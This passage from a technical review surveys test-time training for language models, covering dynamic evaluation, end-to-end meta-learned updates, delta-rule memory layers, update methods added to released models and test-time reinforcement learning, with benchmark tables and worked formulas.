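The reset also improved results in *Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation* (Rannen-Triki, Bornschein and colleagues, 2024), where a model read 100 books in a row, 11.8 million tokens in all. The frozen model's total loss was 26.73 million nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). Continuous updates reduced it to 26.38 million, and adding a reset at the start of each book reduced it to 26.20 million. Without the reset, the model often did worse than the frozen one at the beginning of a new book, because it had specialised in the previous books.

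Rannen-Triki and colleagues also compared updating the weights with lengthening the context window, the text that the model can attend to at once. For models that had not trained on old books, a 512-token window with updates used computation more efficiently than a 2,048-token window. After fine-tuning on such books, the longer window was better. They expected weights to be good at storing style and topic, and context at storing details.

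In its original form, dynamic evaluation took more than three times as much computation as ordinary inference, according to Clark, Guu and colleagues (2022) in *Meta-Learning Fast Weight Language Models*. Most of the extra computation comes from the backward pass through the whole network, which takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass.

### Dynamic evaluation on current models

Surya Saka tested the method on current open-weight models in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (October 2026). A Transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a small feed-forward network. Saka updated only the last matrix of the feed-forward network in each of the last quarter of the blocks. In Qwen3-8B, this was 453 million of about 8 billion parameters. The model read text in chunks of 128 tokens, with the preceding 2,048 tokens as context, and the system took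 one plain gradient step per chunk. The chunks were 256 tokens long for court opinions and for diffusion models.

The test books came from a collection of works published before 1919. Saka used 32,000 tokens from each book, or 16,000 for diffusion models, and chose the best learning rate for each model.

| Model | Type | Books | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Standard attention | 98 | 7% |
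| Qwen3-4B | Standard attention | 20 | 8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Standard attention | 20 | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Hybrid linear attention | 20 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Hybrid linear attention | 10 | 0.8% |
| Nemotron-Diffusion-8B | Diffusion | 10 | 8% |
| DiffusionGemma-26B | Diffusion | 10 | 20% |

Qwen3-1.7B's loss fell on all 98 books, by an average of 0.216 nats per token, or about 19% lower perplexity. The two Qwen3 models improved by 7% on each of two runs of 100 US court opinions.

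Gradient steps lowered the loss more than a longer context did. On 20 of the books, the frozen Qwen3-1.7B had a loss of 3.093 with the 2,048-token window and 3.091 with all 32,000 tokens in context. Gradient steps with the short window reduced it to 2.922. This gain matches the one Saka reports for a tenth of the best learning rate, so the comparison probably understates how much the updates can lower the loss.

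The updates lowered the loss by 0.13 nats in the first tenth of a book, more than half of the 0.24-nat reduction in the last tenth. The model had taken only about 25 steps by the end of that first tenth. Part of the gain may therefore come from adjusting a modern model to old prose in general rather than to the particular book.

Hybrid models replace most of their standard attention layers with linear attention, which already updates a memory with each token. Saka argues that a gradient step therefore adds little. At the learning rate that worked well for the Qwen3 models, the hybrid Qwen3.5-4B got worse on all 12 books tested. Saka treats Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B as a matched pair, but they are separate releases and may differ in more than their attention layers.

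Diffusion language models fill in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one, so their losses are on a different scale and the percentages are not directly comparable. The diffusion models also needed smaller steps. With a learning rate of 0.01 and no limit on update size, Nemotron-Diffusion-8B's loss rose from 9.3 to 41.6 on the first book.

Saka also varied the training method on Qwen3-1.7B. Updating the first quarter of the blocks made the loss slightly worse, while updating the middle quarter gave 83% of the gain from updating the last quarter. Taking four gradient steps per chunk did worse than taking one. Taking larger steps on surprising text did not help, since the most surprising tokens in a court opinion are its docket numbers.

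Reading with updates took 1.34 to 1.49 times as long as reading without them. This takes much less computation than updating the whole network, because the backward pass can stop at the lowest block whose weights may change. However, Saka's system recomputed the 2,048-token window for every chunk, whereas deployed systems normally store those results, so the slowdown relative to an ordinary deployment would probably be greater.

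### Answering questions from the updated weights

A lower loss on a document might mean that the weights had stored its contents. To find out, Saka gave models questions about long documents under three conditions:

- the frozen model sees the full text;
- the frozen model sees only the last 2,000 or so tokens;
- the model sees only those last tokens, but its weights have taken gradient steps on the full text.

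The difference between the first two conditions is the accuracy lost by cutting the document short, and the difference between the last two is how much of that loss the updates recover.

| Test | Model | Full text | Last 2,000 tokens | Last 2,000 tokens, updated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, 4,000 tokens | Qwen3-4B | 84% | 32% | 31% |
| RULER, 4,000 tokens | Qwen3.8-27B | 87% | 40% | 38% |
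| RULER, 16,000 tokens | Qwen3-4B | 81% | 18% | 18% |
| BABILong, 16,000 tokens | Qwen3-4B | 39% | 11% | 12% |
| BABILong, 16,000 tokens | Qwen3.8-27B | 67% | 23% | 23% |
| LongBench-v2 | Qwen3.8-27B | 64% | 42% | 44% |

RULER and BABILong test whether a model can find and use particular items in a long text, and LongBench-v2 consists of multiple-choice questions about long documents. The updates recovered almost nothing on any of them. They seemed to recover five points in a first run of 60 LongBench-v2 questions, but only 1.3 points with 149 questions.

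The results for Qwen3-4B are the most informative. Dynamic evaluation hardly changed the loss of the 27-billion-parameter hybrid, so there was little reason to expect it to store much of the text in that model's weights. Nearly the same recipe had reduced Qwen3-4B's loss on books by 8%, but the model still answered no better than if it had never seen the missing text. These results suggest that someone who can only send prompts to a model would lose little by being unable to update it, as long as the document fits in the prompt.

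Saka argues that the loss can fall without the model learning what the document says, because a gradient step on late layers shifts the general odds of words towards the recent text's vocabulary, frequent names, formatting and tone. This helps with every later token. Suppose a contract sets a penalty of 4,750 euros for late delivery. After a step on that clause, "penalty", "delivery" and the contract's phrasing all become more likely. But to answer a question about the penalty, the model has to connect the question with that sum and keep it apart from the other sums in the contract. Saka argues that a handful of steps on late layers does not form such a connection. The explanation also fits the experiment with the 32,000-token context, since attention can copy from earlier text but does not shift the odds of words in general.

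### Writing facts into the weights

The question-answering tests used chunks of 512 tokens, so a 4,000-token document allowed only about eight gradient steps. To see whether more training would store facts, Saka trained models repeatedly on single sentences. One step on a new fact left Qwen3-4B's recall at 3%, the same as before. After 20 passes, the model always answered correctly when the question repeated the training sentence's wording, but only half the time when the question was rephrased. With the fact in the prompt, it was right 83% of the time.

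The format of the question mattered even more. Saka wrote 100 facts into Qwen3.8-27B using a plain question-and-answer layout. The model recalled 78% of them when rephrased questions used that layout, but only 30% when they used the chat template, the markup that chat models normally receive. When the fact was in the prompt, recall under the chat template was 80%. The training had mostly taught the model to complete a pattern. *Online Learning for LLMs* (2026) mentions a similar failure in adapters trained on documents, where a model could retain a fact but use it to answer the wrong question about the passage.

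Writing facts also damaged other abilities. After 30 facts in a row, Qwen3-4B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 0.865 to 0.485. About 24 of the 38 lost points were due to formatting, because the model left out the expected answer marker in 94 of 200 solutions. When scoring ignored the marker, the score still fell from 0.86 to 0.72. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, did not change, so testing on MMLU alone would have missed the damage. With the learning rate reduced to a fifth, the model stored less than half as many facts and still lost 36 points on GSM8K.

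Saka got much better results with distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model or, in this case, itself with a better prompt. The task was to decide whether sets of three whole numbers follow a hidden rule. First the model classified new examples with the rule in its prompt, and the system recorded its probabilities. Then the system trained the weights until the model gave similar probabilities without the rule in the prompt.

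Saka measured how often the model ranks an example that fits the rule higher than one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Qwen3-8B scored 0.50 after training on the sentence stating the rule, even though it could then recite the rule perfectly. Distillation into a LoRA adapter raised the score to 0.83, close to the 0.84 it reached with the rule in the prompt. A hybrid model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 0.88 both with distillation and with the rule in the prompt.

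In a separate test of side effects, distilling one rule into Qwen3-8B changed its GSM8K score by at most 1.5 points, which is within the noise for 200 problems. Saka concludes that the training objective determines whether a model keeps its general ability. The comparison is not quite even, because it sets one rule in an 8-billion-parameter model against 30 facts in a 4-billion-parameter one. But distillation changed the weights more than training on the facts did, so the size of the weight change alone cannot explain the damage.

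Distillation also has limits. With four times the learning rate and correct labels instead of the model's own, the adapter learned the rule almost perfectly, but the model became much worse at following a different rule in its prompt (from 0.77 to 0.59). The method also depends on the quality of the model's own labels. On CaseHOLD, a test about the holdings of legal cases, training on those labels lowered accuracy from 69% to 65.5%, while training on 1,024 correct labels raised it to 77.5%.

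### Studies that report better answers

Several other studies report better answers after training on unlabelled input, and differences in method explain much of the disagreement with Saka. The closest in design is *ETT* (Zahirnia, Golpayegani and colleagues, 2025). Its system trains on the whole document ten times, where Saka's system read it once, and then answers from the instruction alone. The average score on LongBench, a set of 21 long-text tasks, rose from 9.85 to 12.27 for GPT-Large and from 15.04 to 18.34 for Phi-2. Both are old, small models with short context windows, and the scores are low. GPT-Large improved most on a code-completion task, from 9.12 to 25, but neither model got better at finding the right passage in English text. These results are largely what Saka's explanation would predict. However, Phi-2's score on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages,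 rose from 12.3 to 18.3, so repeated training may store some of the document's content.

Another approach is to train on many questions from the same field. In *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a LoRA adapter to lower the perplexity of unanswered test questions. As in the early work on images, this helps only if the two gradients, here for the question and the answer, point in broadly the same direction. They did in 98.75% of the 400 batches the researchers checked. The method skips questions with a perplexity below about 20, from which the model would learn little, and weights the others in proportion to their perplexity.

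With Llama 3 at 8 billion parameters, ROUGE scores rose from 0.245 to 0.321 on geography questions and from 0.127 to 0.237 on medical ones. ROUGE measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer, so a model scores higher when it picks up the style of a field. Saka found that gradient steps are good at adapting a model to style.

The scores also depend on training with the whole set of test questions. When the system processed the questions in order and updated the weights after every 100, the medical score rose only to 0.134. The GSM8K results are harder to attribute to style, because answers must be exactly right. Llama 3 rose from 76.1% to 80.7% and a smaller, 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 77.6% to 91.0%, but Qwen2.5 gained only half a percentage point.

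Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, took a different route and kept the whole document available while the model answers. In an attention layer, each token produces a query, which the model compares with a key for every earlier token. The better the match, the more of that token's information, its value, flows into the result. In a long text, many irrelevant tokens match almost as well as the relevant one. If at least m of them score within Δ of it, its share of the attention is at most

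1/(1 + m·e^(−Δ))

With a lead of 2, the relevant token gets at most 6.9% of the attention when there are 100 such tokens, and at most 0.07% when there are 10,000. Writing out more reasoning does not solve this, because the model produces the extra text with the same attention.

Query-only test-time training reads the document once and stores its keys and values in the key-value cache. It then takes 32 gradient steps, each on a random span of 128 tokens, and changes only the matrices that produce queries. The cache stays valid, so the model does not have to reread the document. Updating all the weights would change the keys and values, and a single step on a document of 100,000 tokens would take as much computation as generating 120,000 tokens. For an 8-billion-parameter model and a document of 32,000 tokens, the query-only steps increased the time from 89 to 109 seconds. The cache and the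 query matrices are both inside the running model, so a customer who receives only text could not apply the method.

With query-only training, Qwen3-4B's average score on LongBench-v2 rose from 27.0 to 39.6, compared with 33.5 when it used a similar amount of computation for reasoning. On ZeroScrolls, another set of long-text tasks, it rose from 18.4 to 32.5, compared with 23.9 for reasoning. The method did little for several summarisation tasks, where finding the right passage is not the main difficulty. It also did worse than reasoning on short inputs. In 512-token bank records with one planted error, the model found the error 36% of the time with reasoning and 28% with query-only training. Bansal and colleagues picked the learning rate for each dataset using held-out validation examples, which someone with a single unfamiliar document would not have.

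These results are compatible with Saka's. In Saka's test the weights had to replace the missing text, but here the text is still in the cache and the weights only have to help the model find things in it.

In *EASE-TTT*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested query-only training on three models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters and found smaller gains of 2.9 to 5.6 points. They point out that random spans have nothing to do with the question. Their system finds passages that make the question easier to predict, keeps the best four, and trains the queries to direct 60% of one layer's attention to them. This added another 0.5 to 1.9 points.

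A further test on Qwen3-1.7B used the same four passages with the ordinary next-token loss. This scored 30.5 on HotpotQA, about the same as the frozen model's 30.4, compared with 36.6 for training the attention directly. On two other tasks, the next-token loss improved on the frozen model, but by less than training the attention directly did.

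## Models trained in advance to learn as they read

Dynamic evaluation takes gradient steps on a model that wasn't trained for them. Ordinary pretraining optimizes weights to predict well without further changes, but a model that keeps updating its weights needs a low loss after the updates. The weights that predict best without updates can be a poor starting point for them. Several research groups have therefore included the updates in training, so that a few gradient steps at test time improve the model's predictions.

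### Training for the loss after an update

An invented example with a single weight w shows the mismatch. A model reads equal numbers of contracts and novels. Its loss is (w − 1)² on contracts and ¼(w + 1)² on novels. The system takes one gradient step on the first half of each document, with a learning rate of 0.4. The goal is a low loss on the second half, where the loss has the same formula.

| Starting weight | Average loss without a step | Average loss after one step |
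|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| −0.6 | 1.30 | 0.06 |

Ordinary pretraining would set the weight to 0.6, the best value if the weight never changes. But one step removes 96% of the loss on a contract and only 36% of the loss on a novel. A weight that will be updated should therefore start closer to the best value for novels.

Tandon and colleagues turned this idea into a training objective, starting with their toy Transformer without attention. Let W₀ be the weights at the start of a text and ℓ_t the loss on token t. After each token, the system takes a gradient step that changes the weights from W_{t−1} to W_t.

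It therefore predicts token t with the weights W_{t−1}, and its average loss over a text of T tokens is

L(W₀) = (1/T) Σ ℓ_t(W_{t−1}), summed over t from 1 to T

Ordinary pretraining minimises the average of ℓ_t(W₀), as if the weights stayed fixed. Tandon and colleagues' end-to-end test-time training (TTT-E2E) minimises L(W₀) instead. The inner loop takes the same steps on each training text as it would at test time. The outer loop changes W₀ to lower L, averaged over many texts. Researchers call this two-level training meta-learning.

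To improve W₀, the outer loop has to work out how a small change in the starting weights would affect the loss after the steps. In the example, raising the starting weight by 0.01 raises the updated weight for a contract by only 0.002, because a higher start also makes the gradient step smaller. The factor of 0.2 comes from

1 − learning rate × (change in the gradient per unit change in w) = 1 − 0.4 × 2

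So the outer loop's update depends on how the gradient itself changes with the weights, which is a gradient of a gradient. In a real model, the training software computes this by running a backward pass through the whole inner loop, including the inner loop's own backward passes.

Tandon and colleagues tested the objective on small two-block networks and 128-token texts. After ordinary pretraining, gradient steps made the attention-free model only slightly better than it was with no memory. Training with the new objective made it almost as good as a Transformer with attention, and its predictions kept improving as it read.

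*Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) uses the same two-level objective for another purpose, to prepare a model to store its own reasoning attempts in a LoRA adapter. The model then uses the adapter to write a final solution.

### From the toy model to a full design

One step per token is too slow for a large model, because each step has to wait for the one before. It is also unstable, since a single odd token can produce a very large gradient. TTT-E2E therefore takes one step per 1K tokens (about a thousand), using their average loss. But the toy model has no memory of the tokens it has read since the last step. Tandon and colleagues solved this by restoring attention in a limited form called sliding-window attention, in which each token can attend to only a fixed number of preceding tokens, here 8K. The window has to be at least as long as the interval between steps,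 so that the model can still attend to tokens the weights have not yet been trained on.

The full system works as follows:

1. The model reads 1K tokens, predicting each from the preceding 8K at most.
2. The system runs a backward pass through the last quarter of the model's blocks.
3. It takes one gradient step on one feed-forward layer in each of those blocks and leaves all other weights alone.
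4. The model reads the next 1K tokens with the new weights. When it generates text, the system takes a step after every 1K tokens of output.

The attention, embedding and normalisation layers stay fixed because updating them made the outer loop unstable. To protect what the model learned in pretraining, each updated block also has a second feed-forward layer that never changes at test time. The researchers made all the feed-forward layers narrower to keep the total number of parameters the same.

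The number of updated blocks matters because those blocks have to hold whatever the model keeps from earlier text. As texts grew longer, a model with 760 million parameters and 24 blocks fell behind full attention, which lets every token draw on all earlier ones, if it updated only one or three blocks. Updating six was enough to keep up, and updating 12 was hardly better. The changes to the architecture barely reduced the loss by themselves. On texts of 8K tokens, the loss was 2.827 with full attention, 2.825 with the modified model without updates, and 2.805 with updates.

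Clark and colleagues had trained a similar model in 2022. They added one feed-forward layer of fast weights to the end of a Transformer that kept full attention, so their model predicted better but needed no less compute to run on long texts.

### How it compares with full attention

The largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 164 billion tokens. Tandon and colleagues pretrained them on web texts of 8K tokens, then fine-tuned a separate version on books for each context length up to 128K. TTT-E2E had a slightly lower loss than full attention, by about the same margin from 8K to 128K. Sliding-window attention without updates performed worst at 128K. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, two recurrent designs that compress earlier text into a memory of fixed size, also fell behind full attention on longer texts.

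TTT-E2E processed a prompt of 128K tokens 2.7 times faster than full attention on an Nvidia H100. With full attention, each new token takes more work than the last because the model compares it with everything before it, whereas the work per token in TTT-E2E is constant. Nvidia's *Reimagining LLM Memory*, a summary for a general audience, reports a 35-fold speedup at 2 million tokens, but the comparison of losses covers only prompts of up to 128K tokens.

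It is unclear whether the advantage would hold in much larger models. It shrank as models grew to about 760 million parameters, or as training data grew to about 48 billion tokens, and then roughly levelled off. Tandon and colleagues expect the same trend in large production models, but they are extrapolating from models with up to 3 billion parameters.

Most of TTT-E2E's advantage over full attention comes from the early part of a text. It is already ahead in the first 1K tokens, before its first update, and the two methods are nearly level by the end of the context. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the weights of a full-attention model have to suit every position in a long text, while the initial weights of TTT-E2E only have to suit the next 1K tokens, since updates will produce new weights for the rest.

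Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, take this as evidence that the model does not learn much from what it reads. They note that the gap stays roughly constant over the first 8K tokens, when it ought to grow if the updates were accumulating knowledge. They also estimate that the 3-billion-parameter model stores about 1.5 times as much state per text as full attention does at that length. These are fair objections to the results on short texts, but beyond 8K tokens the updates clearly help, because the sliding-window model without them falls far behind.

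Lee and colleagues propose a method that takes no gradient steps at test time. After every 256 tokens, their model makes further passes over those tokens and revises its key-value cache in a way it learned during pretraining. On unfamiliar program code, with one extra pass, a model with 1.2 billion parameters needed 2.1 times less context to match an ordinary one. With three, it needed 2.39 times less. Its lead grew as it read more. Lee and colleagues suggest that a gradient step on the next-token loss is too rigid a rule for learning from a few examples. For their comparison with TTT-E2E, however, they read its figures off a published graph rather than training the two methods side by side.

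### Exact recall and the cost of training

TTT-E2E did badly at recalling a particular detail. In the simplest of three tests, the researchers hid a pass key in a long, unrelated text and asked the model for it. The table shows how often the 3-billion-parameter models answered correctly.

| Length of text | Share of text inside an 8K window | Full attention | Sliding window, no updates | TTT-E2E |
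|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16K | 50% | 100% | 50% | 46% |
| 32K | 25% | 100% | 26% | 24% |
| 64K | 13% | 100% | 13% | 13% |
| 128K | 6% | 99% | 7% | 6% |

TTT-E2E's accuracy almost exactly equals the share of the text that the window covers. The model probably found the key when it was still in the window and kept no trace of it otherwise. Tandon and colleagues explain that compression leaves out details that seem irrelevant, and a pass key has nothing to do with the text around it. Dynamic evaluation of current models had the same weakness, so training a model in advance for its updates does not remove it. NVIDIA compares the updated weights to a brain and document retrieval to a notepad, which remains useful when details matter.

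Training is also slow. At 8K tokens, the length used for most pretraining, TTT-E2E took 3.4 times as long to train as full attention. FlashAttention, the standard software for fast attention, does not support the gradients of gradients that this training needs. At 128K tokens TTT-E2E was 1.2 times faster, but models spend little of their training on such long texts. Tandon and colleagues propose either writing new attention software or starting from an ordinary pretrained Transformer and using the outer loop only for the last part of training, but they did neither. Their models also had no instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so it is unknown how the method would work in a chatbot.

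### Layers that map keys to values

The test-time training layers that Sun and colleagues proposed in 2024 also have an outer loop, but each layer has its own inner loss, whereas TTT-E2E has a single loss at the end of the network. A layer's loss is the squared error of its small model f when it predicts a token's value v_t from the token's key k_t.

After each gradient step, the layer applies f to a third projection of the token, its query q_t, and outputs the result. The outer loop trains all three projections on ordinary next-token prediction, so pretraining in effect determines the task each layer trains on as the model reads.

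If f is a matrix, so that f(k) = Wk, the gradient is 2(Wk_t − v_t)k_tᵀ. With a learning rate of ½ and keys of length 1, the step becomes

W_t = W_{t−1} + (v_t − W_{t−1}k_t) k_tᵀ

This is the delta rule, a much older learning rule. The term in brackets is the difference between the value the layer should return for the key and the value it returns now. After the step, W_t k_t equals v_t.

Suppose a text gives the code for a door as 3 and later changes it to 5. The key is the same both times. Plain linear attention adds each value to its memory, so it returns 3 + 5 = 8 for that key. The delta rule first stores 3, then adds only the difference, 2, so it returns 5.

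The delta rule still amounts to a form of linear attention. Write u_t for the correction v_t − W_{t−1}k_t, and start with W at zero. The memory is then a sum of terms u_s k_sᵀ, and its output for a query q is

W_t q = Σ u_s (k_s · q), summed over all tokens s up to t

So the layer adds up contributions from earlier tokens, weighting each by how well its key matches the query. Standard attention does this too, but it also passes the matches through a softmax function, which turns them into shares that add up to 1. Linear attention leaves out the softmax. The delta rule differs from the plainest form of linear attention only in storing the correction u_s instead of the value v_s. Both keep a single matrix however long the text is, which saves memory but means that different facts have to share the same numbers.

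Sun and colleagues first tested a 125-million-parameter model with a layer that computed every gradient at the initial weights. Computing the gradients at weights refreshed every 16 tokens instead reduced perplexity from 14.05 to 12.35, the largest improvement from any single change. In models of about 1.3 billion parameters, perplexity kept falling as the context grew to 32K tokens, while the recurrent model Mamba stopped improving after 16K.

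Some released models already work this way. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* notes that the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 series use Gated DeltaNet layers. These layers follow the delta rule and add a gate that lets old content fade.

### Deeper memories, and whether they memorise

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, replaced the matrix with a small network of one or more layers and added two terms to the update:

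M_t = (1 − α_t) M_{t−1} + S_t

S_t = η_t S_{t−1} − θ_t ∇ℓ(M_{t−1}; x_t)

M_t is the memory's weights after token x_t. The researchers call the gradient "surprise", because it is large when the memory predicts a value badly. S_t carries over part of the earlier surprise, so the memory also stores what follows an unexpected token. The forgetting rate α_t runs from 0, which keeps everything, to 1, which erases the memory. The model computes all three rates from the current token.

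Behrouz and colleagues combined the memory with attention in three ways. The memory's output can serve as extra context for attention, the memory can run beside attention with a gate that mixes the two, or it can process the text before attention does. They trained models of up to 760 million parameters and reported accurate retrieval from texts of more than 2 million tokens. Others have had trouble checking these results because, as *Titans Revisited* (2025) points out, the paper came without code and left several design choices unclear. Tandon and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter model with similar key-value layers, though not Titans itself, and it found only 1% of pass keys in texts of 128K tokens.

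These designs assume that the layer stores values under their keys and later looks them up. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, found evidence against this in LaCT, a published key-value design. They retrained the model from scratch with the inner loop's steps reversed, so that each step made the layer worse at producing the right value. Perplexity improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19. Replacing the query with the key gave 16.18, though a lookup should fail without a proper query. Taking more inner steps at test time lowered the layer's own loss but made the model's predictions worse.

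Liu and colleagues proved that even a memory with several layers and momentum has the form of linear attention, as long as its last layer is linear and has no constant term. This result explains the effect of reversing the steps, since reversed steps write −u_s instead of u_s and the projections learn during pretraining to supply values with the opposite sign. The result also explains the effect of extra inner steps, which make the attention operation differ from the one used in training.

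In a deeper memory, the features that represent keys and queries can also change as the layer reads, which does not happen in plain linear attention. Reducing LaCT to plain linear attention raised its perplexity only from 16.43 to 16.80. The best version, which updated only the last layer of the memory, had a perplexity of 15.93. The proof does not cover TTT-E2E, because the proof relies on the loss being inside the layer.

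Simple updates are also faster, because a processor can compute many of them at once. Two more papers try to get this speed while still updating at every token. *GradLev* (2026) uses a helper network to predict the updates during training, but not at test time. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) derives a formula that processes a whole chunk of tokens at once and gives the same final weights as separate updates would. Its models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, found a pass key more than 90% of the time in texts eight times as long as those they trained on. A model with updated weights therefore need not have poor recall, at least in this simple test.

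### Adding the updates to released models

Two methods from 2026 avoid pretraining from scratch by starting from released models. In-Place TTT, which Feng and colleagues published in April, uses the last matrix of a feed-forward layer as fast weights. The model reads a chunk of 512 or 1,024 tokens, and the system then adds

η Σ v_t z_tᵀ, summed over the tokens in the chunk

to the matrix. Here η is the learning rate, z_t is the matrix's input at token t, which acts as the key, and v_t is the content to store. Unlike the delta rule, this update does not depend on the current weights, so the system can compute the updates for all the chunks in parallel.

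The choice of v_t determines what the matrix stores. Earlier layer designs derived it from the current token. Suppose a text contains the name "Ada Lovelace" and later the word "Ada" again. The memory helps predict the next word if it has stored "Lovelace" under "Ada", but not if it has stored "Ada" itself. Feng and colleagues proved a simplified version of this point. In practice, their method stores a learned mixture of the tokens that come next in the chunk.

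A released model has not been trained to use such updates, so Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with them on about 35 billion more tokens. They trained a second copy the same way without updates. On RULER, the updates raised accuracy from 74.3% to 78.7% at 64K tokens and from 74.8% to 77.0% at 128K, but lowered it by half a point at 4K. Llama 3.1 8B gained 2.1 points at 64K, and Qwen3-14B gained 2.7.

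TTT-NTP, which Ouyang and colleagues published in June, changes the same matrix, but the value it stores, v_t, comes from the model's hidden state at the next position, just before the feed-forward layer. Attention has already mixed information from the earlier text into that state, so the state reflects both which word comes next and what that word means in context.

The method also updates differently when it answers a request. The model reads the prompt once. The system then takes up to 8,192 of the last tokens and finds the change ΔW that minimises

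‖Y − (W + ΔW)X‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

The columns of X are the inputs z_t, the columns of Y are the contents to store, and λ sets the penalty on large changes. This is ridge regression, which has an exact solution, so the system takes no gradient steps. It adds a scaled version of ΔW to the matrix, generates the answer, and then restores the original weights. Applying the simpler training-time update to the whole prompt at once cut Llama's average RULER score from 55.8 to 12.6, because frequent patterns in the prompt outweighed everything else.

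Ouyang and colleagues compared both methods with the released models and with copies that had the same further training but no updates. The scores are averages on RULER for texts of 4K to 32K tokens.

| Model | As released | Further training only | In-Place TTT | TTT-NTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.8 | 49.9 | 51.8 | 59.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.6 | 62.9 | 62.2 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 86.0 |
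| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.6 | 68.9 | 66.9 | 71.4 |

TTT-NTP beat the released models by 2.9 to 4.1 points. On the shortest texts, it did worse than two of them, by 1.7 points for Llama and 3.5 for Qwen3-4B. Query-only training, which needs no preparation, changed the average by −4.7 to +0.6 points in the same tests.

In-Place TTT scored lower than all four released models, which seems to contradict Feng and colleagues. Much of the disagreement comes from the further training. In this comparison, that training used between 0.1 and 2 billion tokens and made three of the four models worse even without test-time updates. Feng and colleagues used about 35 billion tokens and compared their method with a model that had the same training. The two methods also apply different updates at test time, so the table does not isolate the effect of what they store. A separate experiment on Qwen3-4B changed only what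 was stored, and storing the next hidden state beat storing mixtures of several nearby states by about five points or more at every length.

The evidence from real documents is weaker. Llama's score on 215 questions from LongBench-v2 rose from 25.6% to 31.2% with TTT-NTP, but further training alone raised it to 29.3%, which leaves a difference of about four questions.

### Who performs the update

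Whoever runs one of these models also performs its updates. A company hosting a TTT-E2E model would run a backward pass for each customer after every 1K tokens, and the customer would only have to send text. A hosted copy of Qwen3.5 already performs delta-rule updates whenever someone sends it a prompt.

Customers benefit from the update but can influence the new weights only through the text the model reads, because the developer has already fixed the loss, the learning rate and the layers that change. A customer who wants to train on worked examples with a different loss, or to keep the updated weights for later use, still depends on what the provider allows. Customers can add these methods themselves only to an open-weight model, and doing so takes further training on somewhere between 100 million tokens, as for Mistral-7B with TTT-NTP, and the 35 billion that Feng and colleagues used.

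## Training on rewards from attempts at a single problem

Some requests come with no worked examples or text worth training on, but with an automatic way to score an answer. For example, a computer can time a program and check that its output is correct. The model can then generate its own training data: the system samples many attempts at the problem, scores them, changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely, and repeats. This is reinforcement learning, which developers normally apply to large collections of problems before they release a model. Here the model trains on the one problem it has to solve.

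The score comes from running a program, so the system can't work back from it to the weights as it does from a loss. Instead it uses the probability that the model gave to each of its own attempts:

new weights = old weights + learning rate × average of (advantage × gradient of the attempt's log-probability)

The advantage is positive for good attempts and negative for bad ones. Training on an attempt with an advantage of 1 has the same effect as ordinary training on its text, and a negative advantage makes the text less likely.

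### One great solution instead of a good average

Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues applied this idea to problems in mathematics, programming and biology in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (January 2026). Their method, TTT-Discover, looks for a single solution that beats the best known one.

Reinforcement learning usually maximises the average reward, because people will use the trained model many times. Someone using TTT-Discover keeps the best solution and has no further use for the model. Suppose the best known solution scores 1. One model always scores 0.95, while another scores 1.1 in one attempt out of 100 and 0 in the rest. The first model has a higher average (0.95 against 0.011), but only the second can beat the best known solution, and it has a 99% chance of doing so within 512 attempts.

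Maximizing average reward also gives too little weight to the last improvements. Suppose a program's reward is 1,000 divided by its runtime in microseconds (µs). Speeding it up from 2,000 to 1,900 µs raises the reward from 0.500 to 0.526. Turning a failing program, which scores 0, into one that takes 2,000 µs raises the reward by 0.500, or 19 times as much.

TTT-Discover therefore maximises what the researchers call an entropic objective:

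J = log of the average of e^(βR)

R is the reward, and β controls how strongly the objective favours the best attempts. As β grows, the objective approaches the maximum reward. The advantage of an attempt is its weight minus 1, where

weight = e^(βR) / average of e^(βR)

Take four programs that all work and differ only a little in speed:

| Runtime (µs) | Reward | Reward minus average | Weight with β = 2 | Weight with β = 131 |
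|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.500 | −0.011 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| 1,980 | 0.505 | −0.006 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 1,950 | 0.513 | +0.002 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 1,900 | 0.526 | +0.015 | 1.03 | 3.16 |

With β at 2, a value other researchers had recommended, the advantages are close to zero and the model hardly learns. With β at 131, the fastest program has an advantage of 2.16 and the other three have negative advantages. The 1,950 µs program becomes less likely even though it is faster than average.

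Such a large β could let one lucky attempt dominate the update early in training, when rewards differ widely. TTT-Discover therefore chooses β separately for each group of attempts. It raises β until the weights are about as concentrated as if half the attempts shared all the weight equally (formally, until their KL divergence from equal weights is ln 2). In the example, this gives a β of about 131. A further term lowers the advantage of attempts to which the trained model assigns a much higher probability than the original model did, which keeps the trained model from drifting too far from the original.

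### Choosing which solution to build on

A model that starts from nothing can only get so far in one attempt. The system therefore keeps an archive of earlier solutions and gives the model one of them to improve. It picks the solution with the highest value of

Q + c × range × P × √(1 + T) / (1 + n)

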